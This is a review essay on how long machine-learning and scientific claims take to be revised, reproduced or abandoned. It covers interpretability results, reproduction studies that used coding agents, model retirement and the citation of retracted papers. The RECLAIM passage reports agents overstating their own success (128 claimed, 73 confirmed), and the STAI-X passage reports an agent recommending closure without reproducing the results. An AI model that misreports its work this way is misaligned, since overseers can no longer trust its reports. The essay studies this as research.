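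*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, January 2025) ran a similar test on models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether other words had been correctly marked as activating the feature. Features from trained and random networks got similar scores, and both were far from the scores for a control in which every word entered the network as fresh random noise.

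The 2023 and 2025 results are more compatible than they first appear. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In random networks, features continued to respond to only one or a few words in later layers, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range. A feature that responds only to the word "nature" is easy to describe and so gets a good score, but it reveals almost nothing about what a model has learned.

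The claim that features are easier to interpret than neurons still stands. The revision, about sixteen months after the first 2023 paper, was that a high automated score is not evidence that a model learned the feature. Researchers had a control from the beginning, but they judged it by reading the features of a very small model. Researchers then used automated scoring on larger models without the same check.

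In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the autoencoder partly random instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the directions dᵢ at random values and trained everything else. In another they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to stay fairly close to their random starting points. These are the results they highlight:

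| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because it leaves a lot of room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in a space with 2,304 dimensions, as in one of the models tested.

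A second experiment does not have this weakness. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all the directions were active equally often. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations accurately without finding the right features, although some designs can find them under favourable conditions.

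### Steering and detecting concepts

Researchers also wanted to use features to control a model. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues held a feature at a high value, a technique called steering, and found that the model's text matched their interpretation of the feature. In a famous later example, steering made a model relate its answers to the Golden Gate Bridge.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of steering. Its 500 concepts came from existing lists of feature labels. For each concept, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0 overall.

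Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a passage containing the concept above one that doesn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering, from 0 to 2 | Detection, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
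| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Choosing features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels caused some of the weakness in detection. The same method did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labels partly caused the poor results and suggested that better labels might help.

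In 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed only that steering was possible, and did not claim that it worked better than a prompt. *AxBench*, published fifteen months later, therefore qualifies the claim that features are useful. Its comparison would have been difficult to run in 2023 because it relied on Gemma Scope, a large collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in August 2024. *AxBench* followed five months after that release.

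Sparse autoencoders also did badly in tests of detecting concepts. Researchers usually detect a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported that probes using autoencoder features sometimes did better than ordinary methods on individual data sets, but that adding these probes to a collection of ordinary methods produced no consistent improvement.

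In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported tests of probes for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by types of jailbreak absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

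Smith and colleagues give two possible explanations for this result. The autoencoder may have missed a concept that the model uses, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In the second case, the autoencoder would be working correctly and the probe would be combining many smaller concepts. They did not consider any one negative result decisive, but thought good applications should be easier to find if the method were a large advance.

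Their team decided to give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. The post is a form of self-correction, since the same team had built Gemma Scope seven months earlier. It also reports that the features were useful for quickly finding formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the team then removed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could get similar results on this task too.

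### Replies in favour of sparse autoencoders

The first reply on steering came four months after *AxBench*. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argued that most of the gap would close if researchers chose features by their influence on the model's output. Researchers normally choose features by the text that activates them, which the paper described as a poor guide to steering.

In June 2025, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* defended autoencoders on narrower grounds. It accepts that other methods may work better when a researcher already knows which concept to look for, as in steering and probing. But a probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can't suggest one that nobody has thought of. An autoencoder might, for instance, reveal an unexpected characteristic of patients that predicts their health. The negative results concern known concepts, so they don't refute the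 claim that autoencoders can help discover unknown ones.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited *AxBench* in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features by matching them to the tags on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a post about baseball. With these labels, steering on several forums was about as good as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though still not as good as prompting. When they scored only whether the concept appeared, the gap between features and prompts nearly disappeared.

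The two results are not directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best-matched pairs of features and labels after filtering out weak candidates, while *AxBench* sampled 500 labels. Their result shows that some features steer well, but not whether the typical feature does. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so the concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also state that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept.

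The two replies on steering disagree about why better selection works. Jørgensen and Hansen selected features mainly by the text that activates them, the criterion that the 2025 paper had dismissed. They also filtered features by their influence on the output, but leaving out this step made little difference. Finding out which criterion matters more will require comparing both on the same features and concepts.

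Measurement problems affect both sides of the dispute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined six tests from a widely used collection that does not include *AxBench*. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. One score averaged 0.094, but two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. At some settings, two of the tests gave lower scores as training continued, so an untrained autoencoder would have looked better than a trained one.

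Chanin's estimates can also be used to check the results for the partly random autoencoders, because Korznikov and colleagues used the same language model and layer for their main experiments. The difference between 0.87 and 0.90 in interpretability is larger than Chanin's threshold of 0.016, so the trained autoencoders were probably a little better. The partly random version's lead of 0.01 in changing facts is also above that score's threshold of 0.004, so random variation in the test probably doesn't explain it either. This is only a rough check, since the two studies used different autoencoders and the thresholds leave out variation between training runs.

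### Where a model stores facts

In February 2022, Meng and colleagues described causal tracing, a method for locating a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, inside a language model. The method scrambles the name of the tower so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time. If this brings the answer back, that place carries information about the fact. They found such places in the middle layers and introduced an editing method, ROME, which changes a fact by altering weights there.

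Eleven months later, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits work best in the layer that tracing identifies for a fact, as they should if tracing shows where the model stores that fact. It found no statistical relationship between the tracing results and the success of an edit. Editing layers 4 to 9 could change a fact even when tracing identified a different part of the model.

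The paper then tested four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, in case the original kind was a poor match for tracing. Tracing helped predict success for one of these, but knowing which layer had been edited helped far more. The main result held across several models, data sets and methods.

Causal tracing still measures something, and ROME still edits facts, but tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit. This may be because tracing examines activations while editing changes weights, and information can pass through a layer that did not supply it. Testing the prediction required only methods that Meng and colleagues had already published.

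### Other findings about models

The table covers fact tracing and six other cases. The dates are those of preprints or forum posts, and a lag would be shorter if someone had objected earlier on a forum.

| Claim | Model | First public | Revised | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact | GPT-2 XL and others, public | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months |
| Individual neurons store facts | BERT, small and public | April 2021 | by May 2024 | up to 3 years 1 month |
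| A network trained on Othello represents the board in a non-linear form | small and public | October 2022 | March 2023 | 5 months |
| A network adds numbers by one particular algorithm | one layer, public | August 2022 | June 2023 | 10 months |
| A probe can find what a model knows without labelled examples | several public models | December 2022 | December 2023 | 12 months |
| A known set of components picks out the right name in a sentence | GPT-2 small, public | November 2022 | July 2024 | 20 months |
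| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | private models of many sizes | March 2022 | February 2025 | 2 years 11 months |

Dai and colleagues found "knowledge neurons" in BERT whose activity affected whether the model could state a fact. Niu and colleagues later used similar methods to find neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. The knowledge neurons do affect the model's answers, but the method for finding them isn't specific to knowledge. Niu and colleagues presented their work at ICLR 2024, so their submission may have been public some months before their May preprint.

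The Othello case was partly a confirmation. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves and found that its activations contained the state of the board. Linear probes could not read it well, so it seemed to be an exception to the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Nanda then probed for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, and linear probes worked. Bricken and colleagues describe this as resolving an apparent counterexample. The result strengthened the claim that the network represents the board and refuted only the claim that this representation was not linear.

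Nanda and his colleagues found that a one-layer network did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, by representing the numbers as rotations around a circle. Zhong and colleagues later trained similar networks with small changes in design and found that some used a different algorithm. The original description was correct for the original network, but not for every network that learns the task. The revision came ten months after Nanda's first forum post and five months after the January 2023 preprint.

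Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labelled examples. They relied on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Farquhar and colleagues proved that many other properties can satisfy the mathematical condition based on this rule. In one experiment, they added one of two irrelevant words to each statement, and the method often learned to tell the words apart instead. This refutes the idea that the condition is enough to identify knowledge, but not the accuracy that Burns and colleagues measured on their own data.

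The 20-month case concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this completion. To test the explanation, researchers disable the rest of the model and check how well these heads perform the task alone. Miller and colleagues showed that the result depends heavily on how researchers disable the rest, for example on whether they substitute average activations or activations from another sentence. The heads still matter, but there is no single figure for how much of the behaviour they explain.

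### Late controls and small models

For most of these claims, the experiment that changed the conclusion used only tools and methods that already existed when the claim was made. Dai and colleagues could have searched for grammar neurons in 2021, and Burns and colleagues could have added irrelevant words to their statements in 2022. In the 2026 study, each partly random autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one processor.

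This is easy to overstate in hindsight. A control may be quick to run but hard to think of, and nobody records how long it took to think of. An obvious control also would not have prevented every delay. Yin and Steinhardt revised the claim about induction heads by comparing them with function vector heads, which encode the task that a model infers from its examples. Other researchers did not describe function vectors until October 2023, so this comparison was impossible for the first 19 of the 35 months.

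The size and availability of the model also mattered. The Othello and addition networks are so small that one person can retrain them and inspect every part, and revisions came within a year. The original large models in the induction heads work were private, so Yin and Steinhardt had to test the claim on public ones. Revisions can still be slow for small public models. BERT and GPT-2 small had both been free to download for years, yet claims about them went unrevised for up to 37 and 20 months, respectively.

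## How long confirmation takes

Confirmations are harder to date than refutations because researchers seldom publish a paper just to confirm an earlier result. The reproducibility track at NeurIPS accepted only 16 papers for 2026. Other confirmations are unannounced by-products of research on something else, as with Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels.

The best evidence comes from people who tried to reproduce many papers and kept records. These records show how often attempts succeed and sometimes how long they take. They measure time only from the start of an attempt, so they don't show how long a claim went untested beforehand.

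### One researcher's 255 attempts

Over eight years, Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code, and succeeded with 162. Raff later worked out how long the successful attempts took, using a reference manager that had recorded when each one began and the public history of Raff's software library, which showed when the finished code was added. This gave usable times for 90 of the 162 successes.

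The median time was 53.5 days, but some papers took years, and the mean was 218.8 days. These figures count every day between start and finish, including any that Raff spent on other things, so they aren't effort lags. They aren't calendar lags either, because they exclude the time between a paper's publication and Raff's first attempt.

Raff had no times for the 93 failures and treated each one as censored at 218.8 days, the mean for the successes. Raff reasoned that the failed papers might still be reproducible with more work and had probably taken longer than the successes. Using the median of 53.5 days instead changed the exact results but not the general pattern.

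These assumptions make it hard to estimate how long a typical paper takes. Leaving out the 72 successes with no recorded time raises the share of failures from 36% to 51%. If every failure drops out at day 218.8, only papers that Raff eventually reproduced remain under observation after that. A Kaplan–Meier curve would therefore fall to zero, as if every paper could be reproduced within a few years. Its median would be more than 218.8 days, over four times the median for the successes alone.

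Raff was more interested in which features of a paper go with faster reproduction, and used a Cox model to compare them. Readability had the clearest effect:

| Readability of the paper | Hazard ratio for reproduction |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 4.46 |
| Good | 2.70 |
| Ok | 0.85 |
| Low | 0.27 |

A higher hazard ratio means faster reproduction, because reproduction is the event being timed. At any given point, Raff was about 16 times as likely to finish reproducing an excellently written paper as a poorly written one. Raff's description of the top figure as a 4.46-fold reduction in time is correct only if the hazard stays constant. The ratings are also subjective. Raff recorded the papers' features while trying to reproduce the papers, so one that had already caused months of trouble may have seemed less readable.

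Papers with released code had a hazard ratio of 1.52, although this could easily be due to chance. The code could not have helped directly, because Raff excluded any paper whose code had been used before the reproduction was complete. Raff suspects that released code made success seem more likely and so encouraged more effort.

One person did all this work, and Raff warns that the results may not apply to other people or other parts of machine learning. Job changes, a lack of equipment or working on several projects at once could have lengthened the measured times. Raff therefore calls the findings initial evidence. A better study would be expensive, since 125 people working for the same eight years would put in 1,000 person-years.

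### The ICML 2026 challenge

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, can now make far more attempts to test claims than one person could. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes a challenge that the AI platform organised from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Volunteers chose papers from that year's ICML conference, had their agents test the claims and published a logbook of each attempt. An automated judge then checked the logbooks.

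In August, Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reported the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,221 |
| Logbooks | 6,816 |
| Papers examined | 2,226 |
| Claims extracted from them | 35,908 |
| Papers with at least one verified claim | 51% |
| Papers fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| Papers with at least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Papers on which independent teams got conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

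The bar for counting toward the 51% was low, since papers had about 16 extracted claims each and one was enough. Many of the remaining tests were inconclusive because materials were missing or the agent had run the experiment on too small a scale.

Some of the verified claims had passed a different test from the original. Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required them to try to test a paper's claims even without released code. It also let them replace a closed model with a similar open one, unless the closed model was the paper's contribution. A test with a substitute model is a replication, so a failure may only mean that the two models differ.

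The judge could give conflicting verdicts on a claim without making a mistake. In a reply to a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, another user counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical statement about a setting α that could be as high as 2/3. ProCreations found that it failed at exactly 2/3. Another participant found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because it compared each conclusion only with the evidence in that logbook.

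This claim would not count as confirmed under the coding rule given earlier. If the result at 2/3 is correct, the statement is false as written, even if it holds for smaller values. A coder should record a dispute until somebody checks that result.

Participants earned as many points for falsifying a claim as for verifying it, so they had little reason to prefer either result, apart from a $500 prize for the best falsification. Even so, some falsifications were wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one that the organisers withdrew after discovering that the agent had compared running times in different units. Others held up. Abid mentions a faulty theorem about robustness and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to the same length. Some authors confirmed the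 problems and began correcting their papers.

The challenge re-evaluated papers in a batch, so a lag calculated from its verdicts depends mainly on when Hugging Face held it. The verdicts show that a large group using agents can test thousands of papers in under three weeks, while Raff's 255 attempts took eight years.

### Why success rates differ

A second test of papers from the same conference was less encouraging. SAI, a group co-founded by a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks, fewer than 1% of submissions. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, SAI completed 105 reproductions. For 34 papers, it reproduced more than 40% of the claims, and for only 8 did it reproduce more than 80%. Common problems included missing files, code that would not run and results that did not match.

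The report put the median cost of completely reproducing a paper at about $8,900, and 17 papers would cost more than $100,000. Reproducing one well-chosen result is much cheaper. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and picked the cheapest experiment in each that still supported the main claim. Four agents tried each paper once, at an average cost of $12.21 per run. For one paper, an agent had to come within a stated tolerance of 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 runs, at a cost of about $67 per success.

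The success rate depended heavily on what the authors had released:

| Materials released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| No weights, so the agent had to train the model | 33 | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 33 | 15% |

Releasing some code is often not enough to let others check all of a paper's results. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) examined 100 randomly chosen papers from that conference. Authors had released code for 87, but there were only 8 papers for which an automated audit could find the code behind every result it traced.

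The 73 successes come from between 27 and 73 different papers, because the best agent reproduced 27 by itself, so they do not show that 18% of the papers are reproducible. The failures are weak evidence against the other papers. Unsuccessful runs used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed, so most agents stopped early. In 76 runs the agent followed the method but did not get the published number. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent, the hardware, chance or the paper was responsible, because no human had reproduced the same results on their machines.

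The agents' own reports were unreliable too. They claimed 128 successes, but a separate language model that checked the logs confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 when the checker confirmed 10, while another claimed 19 when the checker confirmed 27. A study that took confirmation dates from agents' summaries would record many confirmations that never happened and miss others.

These rates will probably rise. The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and agents can also be trained for this work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a fairly small model trained to replicate papers did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not seen in training.

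How a paper is divided into claims also affects the rate. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), an agent turned each claim into a target and collected evidence for it. A summary, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, reports that the agent matched all 158 targets in twelve runs on four papers. But repeated runs divided the same paper into targets differently, so two agents could report different percentages for a paper even if every experiment had the same result.

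### Checks before publication

Some conferences test results before they publish papers. Dong and colleagues used an agent to check 133 figures and tables in 36 papers accepted for STAI-X, a 2026 conference. Authors first filled in a checklist explaining how to produce each result and how long it should take. The agent had 30 minutes per figure or table, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise.

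The agent got no new output for 85 of the 133 results. For 68 results, it noted that a full reproduction would need more time or resources than the audit allowed. The reviewers raised 20 problems, mostly missing code, in ten papers. The conference required authors to address these problems before their papers could appear in the proceedings.

The reviewers eventually closed all 20 problems, but in six cases the agent recommended closure without reproducing the result, after checking only that the authors had supplied the missing code. The process was quick compared with published critiques. The second round of agent checks took a median of 22 minutes per paper, though authors had much longer to respond.

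These checks have a negative lag if it is measured from publication. They also leave little public trace, because the correspondence took place in private repositories. Readers can't tell from the text of the final paper which results the agent reproduced and which it had no time to run.

### What a reproduction leaves untested

A claim can be reproducible and still be wrong. Raff cites a 2019 study in which Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 papers on recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will want to buy or watch. They could reproduce 7 with reasonable effort. For 6 of those 7, a properly tuned older method did better than the new one.

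The original numbers were accurate, but they didn't show that the new methods were an improvement. Seven of the 18 papers could be reproduced, and only one of those also held up in a fair comparison. Nobody knows how the 11 that could not be reproduced would have done in such a comparison. Raff acknowledges that the data on 255 papers could not reveal this kind of fault, so the 162 successes cannot all be counted as confirmations.

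In a smaller example from the STAI-X audit, one paper came with instructions for the agent to assemble a table from saved results. In three repeat audits, the agent did so and looked no further. When Dong and colleagues removed the instructions, the agent in one audit traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data. The table was reproducible, but that code used a different threshold from the one described in the paper. Following the authors' instructions saves time but makes it less likely that anyone will find such a mistake.

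Confirming a claim therefore usually takes more work than reproducing it, and the agent projects did not time that extra work. The date of first reproduction is best treated as the earliest date confirmation could have begun.

### Claims about retired models

Some claims can be tested only for a limited time. Many researchers study language models that run only on a company's servers, and the company eventually switches them off. After that, nobody outside the company can repeat their experiments on the same model.

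Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how soon companies retire the AI models used in medical research. They searched the abstracts of papers published from 2022 to March 2026 for the 50 most commonly used models. They found 8,931 uses of a model in 5,242 papers, and 78% of the uses involved a commercial closed model. In about 42% of cases, the company had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to do so within two years.

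The median time from a paper's publication to the retirement of the model it used was 538 days, or about 18 months. This figure covers only models with a known retirement date, so it excludes open models, which anyone can keep, and GPT-4o, the second most used model, for which OpenAI had announced no date. The typical paper in the whole sample therefore has its model available for more than 18 months after publication, but how much longer is unknown.

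The time available to repeat a result can also be much shorter. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, 16 months after releasing it, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out after that. By the time those 57 had gone through peer review and been published, readers could no longer repeat the work. Critics took 20 months to qualify the explanation of how GPT-2 small picks out a name, but they could still test it because anyone can download that model.

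In a survival analysis, a closed model's retirement is a competing risk for any claim about that specific model, so a coder should record it as a separate outcome, with its date. Some checks are still possible after retirement. Researchers can rescore the model's answers if they were saved, and they can test a claim about language models in general on a newer model.

The retirement date may also be too late to use as the limit, because companies can change a model without changing its name. The projects described above mostly avoided this problem. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that needed a paid or closed model, so their success rates don't cover the claims most at risk.

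Even when the model is still available, the paper may not identify it precisely enough for others to repeat the study. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published in the year to July 2026. Only 7 gave a dated version of the model or something equally exact. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days at publication, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the models. Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, so these figures can't be applied to the whole literature.

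Iacono distinguishes between saying that GPT-4o reached a certain accuracy in September 2024 and saying that language models reach that accuracy. The first statement stays true whatever companies release later, while the second may become false within months. Only three of the 40 studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. When a newer model gets a different score, a coder has to check how the original claim was worded. If it named the model and the date, the new score does not refute it, and the claim still counts as unresolved.

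## How long refuted claims stay in use

People may keep relying on a claim for years after it has been publicly refuted. The best data on uptake, the last stage of the lag, are about retracted papers. Machine learning conferences hardly ever retract papers, so the figures come mostly from medicine and biology and are only a rough guide to other fields.

### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the revision histories of English Wikipedia articles. They classed 71.6% of the citations as problematic when first added. Editors had added 51.5% of all the citations before the retraction, and 20.1% afterwards without mentioning it in the text. The other 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

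The problematic citations lasted a median of 1,344 days (3.68 years), measured from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page until editors removed the citation or added a warning to the main text. A warning in the reference list alone did not count as a correction, and counting it would have given a shorter median. When the study ended in October 2024, 278 of the 762 citations in this analysis were still uncorrected, and Shi and colleagues treated them as censored.

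The paper also estimates that 67.3% of the citations were still uncorrected after 1,000 days. For both figures to be right, editors must have worked more than twice as fast between day 1,000 and day 1,344 as they had before. This conflicts with the paper's description of many quick corrections followed by a long tail, so one of the figures may be wrong.

A Cox model showed which features went with faster or slower correction:

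| Feature | Hazard ratio for correction |
|---|---|
| RetractionBot has flagged the citation | 2.34 |
| The paper is free to read | 1.68 |
| The article called the paper controversial when first citing it | 1.63 |
| More tweets about the paper | 1.62 |
| More categories on the Wikipedia page | 1.27 |
| More academic citations of the paper | 0.85 |

For the last three rows, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation. The link with tweets weakened over time, and the ratio had fallen to about 1.3 by day 1,000. The number of people who had edited the page made no detectable difference.

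RetractionBot is a program that marks retracted papers in Wikipedia's reference lists. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as flagged only from the day the bot reached it. If they had counted it as flagged from the start, the bot would have seemed less effective, because the time the citation survived before the bot arrived would have counted as time spent flagged. The flags probably help editors notice a problem, but the study is observational and can't rule out other explanations.

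Highly cited papers took longer to correct, perhaps because volunteer editors hesitate to challenge them. Researchers seem to behave differently. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* found that highly cited papers tend to lose a larger share of their citations after retraction, compared with similar papers that were not retracted. Specialists may hear about the retraction of a famous paper in their field sooner than volunteer editors do.

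### Citations in research papers

Cor and Sood (2022), in *Propagation of Error*, collected more than 74,000 citations of 3,029 retracted articles from all disciplines, up to August 2016. At least 31% of the citations came a year or more after the retraction. This share doesn't measure how long the articles kept being cited, and it would have been higher with longer follow-up because most of the retractions were recent.

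After retraction, citations per year fell by about half, while citations of other articles from the same journals and dates stayed roughly level. But papers that cited an article after its retraction were only slightly more likely than earlier ones to mention a problem with it. In a random sample that Cor and Sood checked by hand, 97.7% of the 87 papers published before the retraction or in the same year mentioned no problem, compared with 91.4% of the 256 published later. Explicit mentions of the retraction itself may be rarer still. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a biomedical study that found them in 5.4% of the passages citing retracted papers.

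One of Cor and Sood's examples is a 2005 report that human stem cells can spontaneously turn cancerous in the laboratory. The researchers retracted it in August 2010, after failing to replicate the result and as evidence grew that the cell cultures had been contaminated. By January 2022 it had received more than 400 further citations, including one in December 2021.

A failed replication reduces citations less than a retraction does. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) examined 228 papers and estimated that citations declined by an average of 14% over 14 years. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* compared failed with successful replications of 98 articles and found a difference in citations of only 5% to 9%, which could be due to chance. These figures are probably a better guide to machine learning than the 50% drop after retraction, since refutations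 in that field come as critiques and failed replications. Some of the gap between retractions and failed replications is reasonable, because one failed replication is weaker evidence than a retraction for error or fraud.

### Approving and critical citations

Citation counts overstate how long people believe a refuted claim, because some citations criticize the claim and others concern a different part of the paper. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that citations of retracted articles with a lot of media coverage rose after retraction. Some of the citing authors probably knew about the retraction and were discussing it, while others may never have seen the notice.

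To separate approval from criticism, somebody has to read the sentences around each citation. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, used four classes, shown here with invented sentences about a refuted defence called D:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Favourable | "D protects classifiers against altered pictures." |
| Equivocal | "Researchers disagree about whether D works." |
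| Unfavourable | "D fails against attacks designed for it." |
| Unclassifiable | "We use the same photographs as the paper on D." |

A second person checked every classification, and 5% were changed after discussion. Cor and Sood recorded only whether a citing paper mentioned a problem, so their 91.4% includes citations that belong in the last class. Also, 39 of the 100 retraction notices they sampled listed plagiarism or duplicate publication as a major reason, and a copied result may still be true.

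Hardwicke and colleagues applied their scheme to psychology studies that much larger replications had contradicted. For a 1988 study of whether facial expressions affect feelings, the share of favourable citations fell from 88% in the year before the replication to 78% in the years after it, while the unfavourable share rose from zero to 7%. For a study claiming that self-control runs down with use, the favourable share fell only from 79% to 77%, and in 2019 only 18% of the papers citing the study also cited the replication.

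Some researchers know that a claim has been refuted and still support it. Across all the cases, 60 papers cited both the original and the replication but still supported the original, and 31 of them gave a reason. A measure of uptake should count those 31 separately, as disagreement with the refutation.

The coder also has to check which claim each citation concerns. A 2006 paper in *Science* by Worm and colleagues, on the loss of marine species, included a much-criticized projection that all the species then fished would have collapsed by 2048. *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited the 2006 paper and found that only 73 (11%) mentioned the projection. Treating every citation as support for the projection would overstate its use at least ninefold. Branch had written one of the rebuttals, so he had no obvious reason to play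 down the projection's influence.

### The Distill critique

Schaeffer and colleagues use the *Distill* critique mentioned earlier, which has 2% as many citations as the original paper, as an example of low visibility. In the original paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (May 2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that altered pictures fool classifiers by changing patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right label. They altered pictures so that a classifier mistook them for another class, relabeled them as that class, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier did better than chance on ordinary pictures, so the alterations must have contained useful patterns.

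Three months later, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made altered pictures without such patterns. They fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time but carried over to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for pictures made by the standard method. Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment with ten classes of picture. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 23.7% after training on the standard kind and 2.5% after training on the new kind. Guessing would give 10%. Nakkiran concluded that adversarial examples exist both with and without such patterns, which at most qualifies the original claim.

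*Distill* published the original team's reply on the same day as the critique. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, thanked Nakkiran for pointing out the likely misunderstanding, and promised to clarify their paper. Anyone who cites the paper for its main finding, which Nakkiran accepted, has little need to cite the critique. Some researchers may also have cited the combined entry for the whole exchange, *A Discussion of 'Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features'* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

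Rebuttals usually get few citations. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), seven disputed papers in fisheries science averaged 17 times as many citations per year as their rebuttals, so the rebuttals got about 6% as many. The *Distill* figure is lower, but a low citation count doesn't show whether Nakkiran was right, because researchers may overlook a sound critique or sensibly disregard a bad one. The experiments and the original team's acceptance of them are much better evidence.

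### A proposal to track "vampire articles"

Researchers sometimes call a retracted article a "zombie" if others still cite it with approval. *Irreproducible research and a typology of replication efforts* (Treves, Chinn and Krofel, 2026) proposes the term "vampire" for an article that nobody has retracted or corrected and that people still cite approvingly in research, policy or private communications, even though its finding is irreproducible. A finding counts as irreproducible if replications have failed or if nobody can attempt one.

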